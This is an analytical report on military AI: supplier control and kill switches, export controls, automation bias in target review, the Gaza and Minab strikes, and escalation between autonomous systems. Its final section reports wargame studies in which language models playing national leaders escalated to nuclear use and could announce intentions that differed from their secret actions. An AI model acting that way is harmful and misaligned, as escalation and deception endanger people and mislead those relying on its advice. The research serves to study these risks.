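The 2024 paper "Mind the Gap" identifies personal data as the main concern. Commercial models learn partly from such data, some of it scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same data can be used for surveillance and to compile target lists. The paper cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli decision-support systems that used personal data in Gaza. None of the three is a foundation model, so they show that armies can use personal data for targeting, but not that a commercial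 model has given a foreign army this ability.

The argument against compute thresholds is the strongest, particularly for weapons, because a program that recognises tanks can be tiny compared with a chatbot. The argument about weights goes too far. Extracting a whole model through questions is much harder than downloading it, and one of the studies that Khlaaf and colleagues cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, concerns extracting only part of a model. A model's information about a person can also be months old, but an attacker needs that person's current location.

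President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Armed forces have moved away from the paper's main recommendation, which was to consider keeping military AI separate from commercial models. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Bego reports that the platform offers commercial models to its three million staff. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Together with the Chinese experiments with DeepSeek, these deals support the prediction that commercial models would spread into military use. But the armies got the models through contracts and open downloads, and did not need to extract anything in secret.

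### Who can change the software or switch it off

The United States and China can largely compel their own firms to supply what they need. Gupta argues that middle powers, which have military ambitions but cannot make every component themselves, depend on foreign chips, models and cloud services. She reports that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. South Korea has committed $75 billion to national AI, but its own model runs on chips from the American firm Nvidia. Even a country that owns its model can therefore need a foreign firm's permission, or at least its deliveries, to keep using it.

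The supplier's power depends on where the software runs. If an army sends its drone video to a foreign cloud service for analysis, the supplier can cut it off at any time. Gupta recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding area at the request of the White House. Gupta also warns that a supplier's government could use a "soft kill switch" to have the service secretly slowed or made less accurate. She offers no documented case, and one would be hard to prove because services also slow down for ordinary reasons.

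A munition with all its software on board keeps working when the supplier ends the service, but its owner may be unable to alter it. When India bought Rafale fighters, France withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorisation to add its own weapons. If a supplier withheld the code for target recognition software in the same way, an army that discovered a dangerous error would have to wait for the supplier to correct it. The software would also become outdated, because enemies change their disguises, as Ukrainian developers found.

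Regular updates solve that problem, but they also let the supplier change what the weapon recognises after the buyer's officers have tested it. What the officers learned from those tests may not apply to the updated version.

An army can avoid some of this dependence by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. It still needs chips, but no supplier can switch the model off. The army also inherits whatever the developers put into the model. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that attackers can plant malicious examples in the huge web datasets used for training, and that users of commercial models cannot trace all the data and human labour behind them.

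### Why export controls miss software

Governments designed many arms-export controls around physical equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states, applies its strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A Shahed drone can fly up to 2,000 kilometres, but its warhead is much too light for the strictest category. Range and payload also don't indicate whether a person or software selects the target. Horowitz points out that the remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper differs from a version flown by an algorithm only in its software.

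A company could export a remotely piloted drone under licence and later send the software that makes it autonomous. The law may require a licence for the software too, but officials are less likely to notice a file than an aircraft. If a researcher has already published the code, the buyer can download it.

Controls on components have a similar weakness. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI has no distinctive part that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They cite encryption software, which the United States tightly controlled before relaxing the rules after a long dispute in the 1990s.

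Export controls still have an effect when a state needs scarce hardware. American restrictions on advanced chips make it harder for China to train the largest models. A product made abroad may also need a US licence if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent or more of it. Complete drones and missiles are easier to stop than software, though US law also covers some technical data about weapons.

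Chip controls are less effective once an algorithm has been trained, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. They can slow a state that wants to develop the software for a large swarm, but they will hardly slow one that wants to add a small, existing recognition program to munitions it already owns.

### What a buyer may not know

The route by which a state gets a weapon affects what it can find out about the weapon's failures:

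| Route | Who can usually change the software | What the new owner knows about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic development | The state's own engineers | The full test record, if they kept one |
| Purchase | The supplier | What the supplier discloses |
| Joint production | Whoever the contract allows | The partner's results, if the contract covers them |
| Adapting an open model | The state's own engineers | Its own tests, but often little about the training data |
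| Copying a captured weapon | Possibly nobody at first | What its troops saw when the enemy used it |

A manufacturer's accuracy figure may be true and still mislead a buyer who fights somewhere else. Suppose a munition's software selects as targets 95 per cent of military vehicles and, wrongly, 2 per cent of civilian ones. In the manufacturer's trials, half of the 200 vehicles were military. The software selected 95 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so 98 per cent of its selections were right. The buyer then uses the munition near a town where only 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. Of every 1,000, the software will select nine or ten military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. Two-thirds of its selections are now wrong, although its error rates for each type of vehicle have not changed.

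A purchased weapon may also work less well than advertised if the surroundings differ from those in its training data, a weakness Scharre pointed out. A system trained to recognise Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do badly with another army's trucks in a desert. To test for this, the buyer needs pictures of its likely enemy's vehicles and of local civilian traffic. A state that has not fought recently may have few pictures of the enemy's vehicles.

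Live trials alone cannot easily fill the gap. If a munition costs $35,000, fifty test launches cost $1.75 million, which many governments could afford. But even if all fifty succeeded, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Running the software on recorded video would allow far more tests for less money, if the supplier permits it and the buyer has staff who can interpret the results. Gupta proposes that contracts for military AI require suppliers to disclose the source of their training data and any important change in accuracy. The government that licenses the export could require the same disclosures.

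Operators need this knowledge too. A short course can teach soldiers how to launch a weapon without teaching them when not to. If the crew hasn't been told that the software confuses buses with army trucks at dusk, they cannot allow for the error. Their commander can still limit the area, the time and the type of target, as the Geneva text calls for, but cannot judge whether those limits are tight enough.

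## How control weakens when operators are nominally in charge

A commander who doesn't know how a weapon fails can still require an officer to approve every strike. But the officer will stop few mistakes if they have only seconds to look, no evidence beyond what the software shows, or hundreds of other proposed strikes waiting. Officers also need training in the errors to expect and the ability to refuse without risking their careers.

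### One minute per target

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 120 targets an hour to two reviewers who split the work, so each has one minute per target. If the system starts proposing 240 an hour, they have 30 seconds per target. The army can restore the full minute only by adding reviewers or acting on fewer proposals. Otherwise the reviewers have to skip some of their checks.

| Time to check one target | Reviewers on duty for 120 targets an hour | Reviewers on duty for 240 targets an hour |
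|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 120 |

An army that works around the clock in eight-hour shifts needs three times as many people as one that works a single shift. Requiring two reviewers to approve each target doubles the number of reviewers needed, so an army that adopts this rule without hiring anyone halves the time each reviewer has per target.

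Even when a person approves every strike, mistakes can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors when they have a minute for each proposal but only half when they have 30 seconds. At 120 proposals an hour, with a minute for each, six are wrong and two get through. At 240 an hour, with 30 seconds for each, twelve are wrong and six get through. The number of proposals has doubled and the number of mistaken strikes has tripled.

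Reviewers can spend ten seconds on a tank in an open field and several minutes on a house. Varying the time this way helps if they can tell which cases are doubtful, but a wrongly identified target that looks like an ordinary military one will get only ten seconds of review.

Extra time also does little for a reviewer with no other source of information. If the label on the screen and the photograph beside it come from the same old file, ten minutes of study will probably confirm the label. The reviewer would need a recent image, or an analyst who knows the place.

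Software can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The effect on control depends on what the people who were no longer needed had done. If they mostly copied coordinates from one system to another, doing without them would not weaken control, but some of them may have been checking the targets.

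An operator's formal authority to refuse can be weak in practice. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. An organisation can also make reliance on the machine its normal practice. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of relying on automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice is obeying its organisation, so teaching the crew to be sceptical would not be enough.

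### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or the enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

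Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. The fall at the upper end is less certain, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The measure also counts people who accept a good correction, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse.

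In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent. These estimates adjust for skill in the practice rounds, but they can't separate the effect of military training from differences in who attends West Point.

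The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer, and the cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with advice from an algorithm. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed would then seem to count as rejecting advice.

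Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants had been reminded that errors could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

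| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, a machine's verdicts appeared only in a text box, and people still changed 65 per cent of the answers that conflicted with them. People who changed their answers had initially been less confident in them.

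The gap between these results and the 23 per cent in the nine-country survey is partly due to a difference in counting. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the survey's figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer. If the advice disagreed about half the time, the survey's participants gave way in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements. Much of the remaining gap may arise because the survey's participants could usually compare the visible parts of the aircraft with a guide, whereas participants in the other experiments had only a fading memory to check against. A reviewer who sees only the software's own evidence is closer to the position of participants in those other experiments.

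None of the participants were in combat. Because the advice was random, the experiments can show that bad advice makes people abandon correct answers, but not how often this happens in a military headquarters. Officers there might be harder to mislead because they have colleagues, lawyers and sometimes months of experience with a system, though exhaustion, fear for their own troops and a commander who wants more strikes could have the opposite effect. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could also reject the advice without consequences, so the experiments don't show how officers would respond if they had to defend a refusal.

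Some evidence suggests that people resist deferring to machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted a robot's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not notice it, and someone who distrusts a robot's moral judgement can still trust it to recognise a truck.

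Better software may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct proposals has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Gaza and the threshold for a target

In Gaza, the dispute has been about how much time operators had to review targets. Israel's armed forces used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said Lavender produced potential targets and operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think these reports were probably wrong. On their account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted under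 Israel's rules of engagement.

When an AI system lists suspected fighters, much of the human control may lie in setting the threshold for inclusion. Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are not fighters, and a looser one produces 3,000, of whom 450 are not. A commander who chooses the looser threshold makes one decision about thousands of people, and accepts nine times as many wrong names before any review begins. Reviewers can then apply the rules correctly and still approve many of those names.

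The two accounts could also both be true, because a lower threshold makes the list longer, which leaves less time for each name unless the army adds staff. To find out what happened, an investigator would need records of how long reviewers spent on each name, how often they refused and who the people on the lists turned out to be. The published accounts do not settle any of these points.

### The school in Minab

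On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A Tomahawk flies to a location chosen in advance, so the dispute is about how the school became a target.

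The building was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

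Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many smaller failures led to the strike. The government wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm targets. The officials also blamed gaps in intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

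Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives details of the last two. US Central Command had cut its civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the site. Some staff at the command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. If so, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of error because their participants never had to notice a problem the software had failed to flag.

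Former military officials gave a different account in March, blaming the people who collect intelligence and compile target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said AI mostly helps the US military with unknown or moving targets, while the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades. Reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt it.

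The armed forces and the supplier have given only partial answers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that AI helped staff process large amounts of information and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The Pentagon told the Los Angeles Times that the incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. According to Focus.ua, the company has since added functions to Maven for rechecking intelligence and looking for reasons to remove a site from the target list.

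Maven's role in choosing the school remains unproven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the site. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, says nothing published shows that the software chose the school on its own. A recommendation could mean that the software found the site, or only that it moved an old entry up the list. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and much of the later coverage adds little independent confirmation because it repeats Bloomberg's account.

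How rushed the reviewers were is also unclear. Dnevni avaz's *SAD vjerovatno koristio umjetnu inteligenciju u napadu na školu u Iranu*, a Bosnian summary of a report in The Times, converts the first day's strikes into about 42 proposed targets an hour. At that rate, two reviewers would have had just under three minutes per target, but nobody has published the number of reviewers. The rate is also based on the 1,000 targets that American forces hit, many of which staff may have reviewed days or years earlier.

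The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but a person can do that without verifying the target. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. The evidence so far points most strongly to bad information as the cause, since more time with the same record would probably not have saved the school. Haste may still have mattered if it discouraged someone from requesting a newer image or a second opinion.

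Automation could weaken later checks in the same way. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If the justification relies on the same outdated record as the targeting, a lawyer may find the two consistent and miss the error.

### How practice lowers the standard

Standards of control can also fall when no one has made an error or given an order. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 types of loitering munition and examines their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Most manufacturers of these munitions say that an operator must authorise each strike, can watch the weapon through a data link and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting has nevertheless made it less certain where, when and against whom some of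 these weapons use force, so control over a particular attack may be "more nominal than meaningful".

Bode and Watts think operators' reliance on automated functions has changed what armies regard as acceptable. A manufacturer adds a function that finds possible targets, and operators come to rely on it. Other governments see the weapon in use and don't object, so the next army to buy one treats that way of operating as normal. Each step is small enough that no minister has to approve a lower standard of human control. Bode and Watts write that nobody has openly acknowledged or scrutinised the resulting precedents.

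The choice of targets appears to have widened. The early Harpy attacked radar stations. Later munitions were designed to attack armoured vehicles and people, and armies have used some of them in populated areas. An operator in such areas has to notice much more, such as a family entering a building, and often has only a small camera and the last seconds of the flight in which to do so.

The catalogue is better evidence that use of these weapons is widening than that human control over them is weakening. Bode and Watts relied on public information, and they acknowledge that its limits fundamentally affect what anyone can know about the quality of control. They also found references to AI for only two of the munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Showing that control has weakened would require comparing how closely operators supervised similar attacks in different years, and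 armies rarely release such records. Bode and Watts therefore want states to disclose more about how operators are trained and how they control these weapons.

The same mechanism could apply to target review. A team that spends ten minutes on each target in the first week of a war may spend two in the fourth. If no one reports a mistake, two minutes starts to look like enough. But mistakes may go unreported because nobody has investigated the strikes.

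### When automation could spare civilians

People also make fatal mistakes when they ignore machines. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. If they had trusted the system more, everyone on board the airliner might have survived.

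Minab supports a similar argument. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school, and that AI can examine far more of both than people can. Software could compare every site on a target list with recent images each night, which analysts would be unlikely to do for thousands of sites. Unlike automation that proposes extra targets, which leaves reviewers less time, this would give them more information.

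The accuracy of targeting software depends on the task. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures how well software would find an uncamouflaged school.

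Better accuracy might not reduce the total harm if automation also lets an army strike more targets. If an army makes 1,000 strikes and 4 per cent hit the wrong target, it makes 40 mistakes. If automation halves the error rate but the army makes 3,000 strikes, it makes 60. An army that claims its software protects civilians should therefore publish both its error rate and its total number of mistakes.

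A fair test would use files on past targets that investigators have since confirmed as military or civilian. Some teams would review the files with the software and others without it, under the same time limits. If the teams with software approved fewer civilian sites and missed no more military ones, the case for automation would be much stronger. The test should include outdated records like the one for Minab, because a system that recognises tanks very well can still rely on an old label.

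The share of proposals that reviewers refuse is harder to interpret. A refusal rate of 1 per cent could mean the software is excellent or reviewers approve almost everything. To tell the difference, an army could slip 50 known errors into 1,000 practice files. Reviewers who find 45 of them are exercising some control, but if they find only five, they are mostly approving whatever the software proposes.

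### Why new adopters may differ

No experiment has compared states that have used these systems for years with states that have just bought them, but existing evidence suggests that training could be one important difference. A new adopter may give its operators a short course, which could leave them with a modest knowledge of AI. In the nine-country survey, respondents with that level of knowledge relied on AI most heavily.

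Good training can create a different weakness. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they heard that an adviser, whether human or AI, had been through extensive testing, against 4.6 per cent otherwise. Members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but a buyer who has only the supplier's word for the testing could end up with well-trained officers who trust the wrong system.

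A small ministry of defence may not have the people to carry out legal review. Its lawyers need to understand test results as well as the law, and they need time to repeat the review when the supplier changes the software. An army that has never kept a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites also has nothing to check a proposed target against.

New adopters may have the advantage of a smaller workload. If an army considers 20 targets a day, two reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 48 minutes for each target, so they could telephone someone who knows the area. A small army loses this advantage if it buys the software to strike as fast as a large one.

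Experience doesn't guarantee that a military will be careful, either. The United States had decades of practice, military lawyers and a team for protecting civilians, but it cut that team at Central Command to one person before the war with Iran. A country that set up such a team only last year and kept it might review its targets more carefully.

Testing before purchase could narrow the gap between new and experienced users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US government certify systems before it awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. A smaller buyer could ask for the same evidence, though a supplier may refuse if the order is only a few dozen munitions. That buyer can still test its own reviewers by planting errors in old files, which takes a few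 days of staff time.

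## What can happen when several states' autonomous systems meet

An army can test its own software and reviewers, but it can seldom test either against a rival's weapons, because the rival keeps the weapons' software secret. When two states' autonomous systems meet, both can work as their designers intended and still start a fight that neither government wanted.

### How two sound systems can start a fight

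Suppose states A and B patrol a disputed stretch of sea with armed drones. A's engineers have programmed their drones to approach any unknown aircraft and identify it by camera. B's engineers have programmed theirs to send a radio warning to any aircraft that approaches and to fire if it keeps coming. Both rules are sensible, since A wants to avoid shooting at strangers and B wants to avoid losing drones to a surprise attack. But A's drone has no software for interpreting B's warning, so it keeps coming and B's drone shoots it down. A's other drones then return fire, as their rules require, even though neither state's system has malfunctioned.

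Whether the fight grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose A launches two drones for every enemy drone in the fight. Its engineers tested this rule against a simulated opponent that launched one drone for every two it faced, and the numbers stayed level. But the real B launches one for one, so the number of drones doubles with each full exchange. If both sides have enough drones, a fight that began with one involves about a thousand after ten exchanges, which take five minutes at 30 seconds each. In general, the fight grows if the two response rates multiplied together exceed one. Neither government could have calculated this in advance, because each knew only its own rate.

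In five minutes, an officer could notice that something is wrong, but probably couldn't find out what happened, reach a superior and get a message to the other side. The officer could switch off A's drones at once, but B's might go on firing at them, so the officer has a reason to hesitate.

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, then recovered much of the loss. Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

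The regulators found no manipulation. According to Drum's (2010) summary of their report, a single firm was selling about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect its investments. This firm and other sellers drove the price down by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 in the afternoon, according to details quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading then paused for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed.

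Paul Scharre called the military equivalent of the 2010 stock market "flash crash" a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). He also pointed out that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, while battlefields have no such fail-safe. After the crash, US exchanges had to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a rule works because every trader has to obey the exchange. Two enemies have no comparable authority over them, and the winning side would be worse off if it stopped.

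The comparison also overstates the danger in one respect, because drones take far longer to reach their targets than programs take to trade, so most armed clashes would unfold more slowly than the crash did. But it understates the danger in other ways. Trading programs interacted every working day, and their owners still did not foresee what would happen. Armies would have much less experience of each other's systems, and deaths, unlike a fall in an index, cannot be reversed.

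A state can build a halt into its own weapons without other states' agreement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those used in stock markets. In the example of the two patrols, if A limits its drones to one launch for every two enemy drones, the two sides' response rates multiply to a half and the fight dies out, even though B has changed nothing. But an enemy that learns of the limit can send more drones than the rule allows A to answer.

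Rules that only one state adopts may still be worth having. Breaking Defense describes a wargame that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution about encounters between uncrewed American and Chinese vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. The resulting report urged Washington to lead on rules for avoiding collisions, and the players saw value in doing so even without Beijing's agreement.

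### How much the number of states matters

As more states acquire autonomous weapons, the number of pairs that could clash grows faster than the number of states. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an unintended clash, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one clash is then 1 − 0.999 raised to the power of the number of pairs:

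| States | Pairs | Chance of at least one clash in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 4% | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% | 85% |
| 30 | 435 | 35% | 99% |

This calculation shows why proliferation could matter even if no weapon becomes more dangerous, but its numbers are not a forecast, because most pairs of states' systems, such as Brazil's and Mongolia's drones, never meet. If each state has only two rivals nearby, 30 states form 30 pairs that could clash, and the yearly chance of a clash is 3 per cent instead of 35. Going from 5 states to 30 then multiplies the risk by about six, the same factor as the increase in states.

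The risks are not independent either. If many states buy the same software, one flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, where all 435 pairs clash together or not at all, the chance of any clash in a year falls to 0.1 per cent, but a clash would involve every state. The average number of clashes per year is the same as if the pairs were independent. Alliances also connect the risks, because a fight between two states can bring in a third whose weapons have not encountered any other state's.

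The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. Assuming 0.01 per cent instead would make the yearly chance for 30 states 4 per cent, and assuming 1 per cent would make it 99 per cent, so the calculation can support almost any conclusion about the size of the danger.

It also treats every pair alike, although the number of encounters probably matters more than the number of states. Suppose two large rivals' drones meet 1,000 times a day and each encounter has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a clash. The chance of at least one clash in a year is then about 31 per cent, nearly as high as for all 435 pairs in the table combined. A great power that gives its whole drone fleet more autonomy could add more risk than twenty small states that each buy a few munitions.

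### Wargames with human players

Since armies have so little experience of such encounters, researchers have staged them. The best-known attempt is reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast.

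In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that no player intended. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but it became "a different game" when the fighting reached people and caused the first deaths.

To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is a risky way to signal, because a rival may learn of the change only when the weapon fires. The RAND team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when the other side wants to de-escalate.

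The game shows how unintended escalation could happen but not how likely it is. The systems were imaginary, so somebody had to decide how they would behave, and there was no matching game without autonomous systems for comparison.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later set of games that did include such a comparison. Researchers ran these crisis simulations in early 2023 and randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which continued to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other instruments. But the CSIS games tested how people react to uncertainty about a rival's AI, while in RAND's game the machines took part in the fighting. Leaders could therefore still lose control of their own systems even if a rival's AI did not change their strategy.

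Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that deterrence rarely fails mainly because of a single technology, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older causes of war. If that is right, autonomous patrols would be most dangerous between states that already expect to fight.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. The experiments are relevant to a headquarters that asks AI for advice, or one day lets it act, while its weapons are already in a confrontation. These models do not steer the drones themselves.

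*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation using models that developers have long since replaced. In each run, the same model controlled eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

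The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and averaged the daily totals across nations. None of the models reduced tension significantly over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26. It took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run, 0.21 per cent of all its actions in that scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time.

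Two studies from 2026 used much newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

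| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7%, by its own choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, each time after a simulated accident |

Each model seems to have had 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. The middle column may also be too high, because a threat of strategic attack ranks above tactical use on Payne's scale, and a model that made such a threat without firing anything would seem to be counted there.

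GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Models de-escalated only by using less force, and none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

The simulated accidents in these games come closest to the problem of two systems meeting. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited. An accident turned this into all-out war. The opponent saw only the result and could not tell that GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller attack.

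*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of games. It used 151 scenarios in 9,514 versions, and each model answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent.

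GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap in results. Some of it comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in 28 per cent of such games. The rest probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating, in games that always produced a winner.

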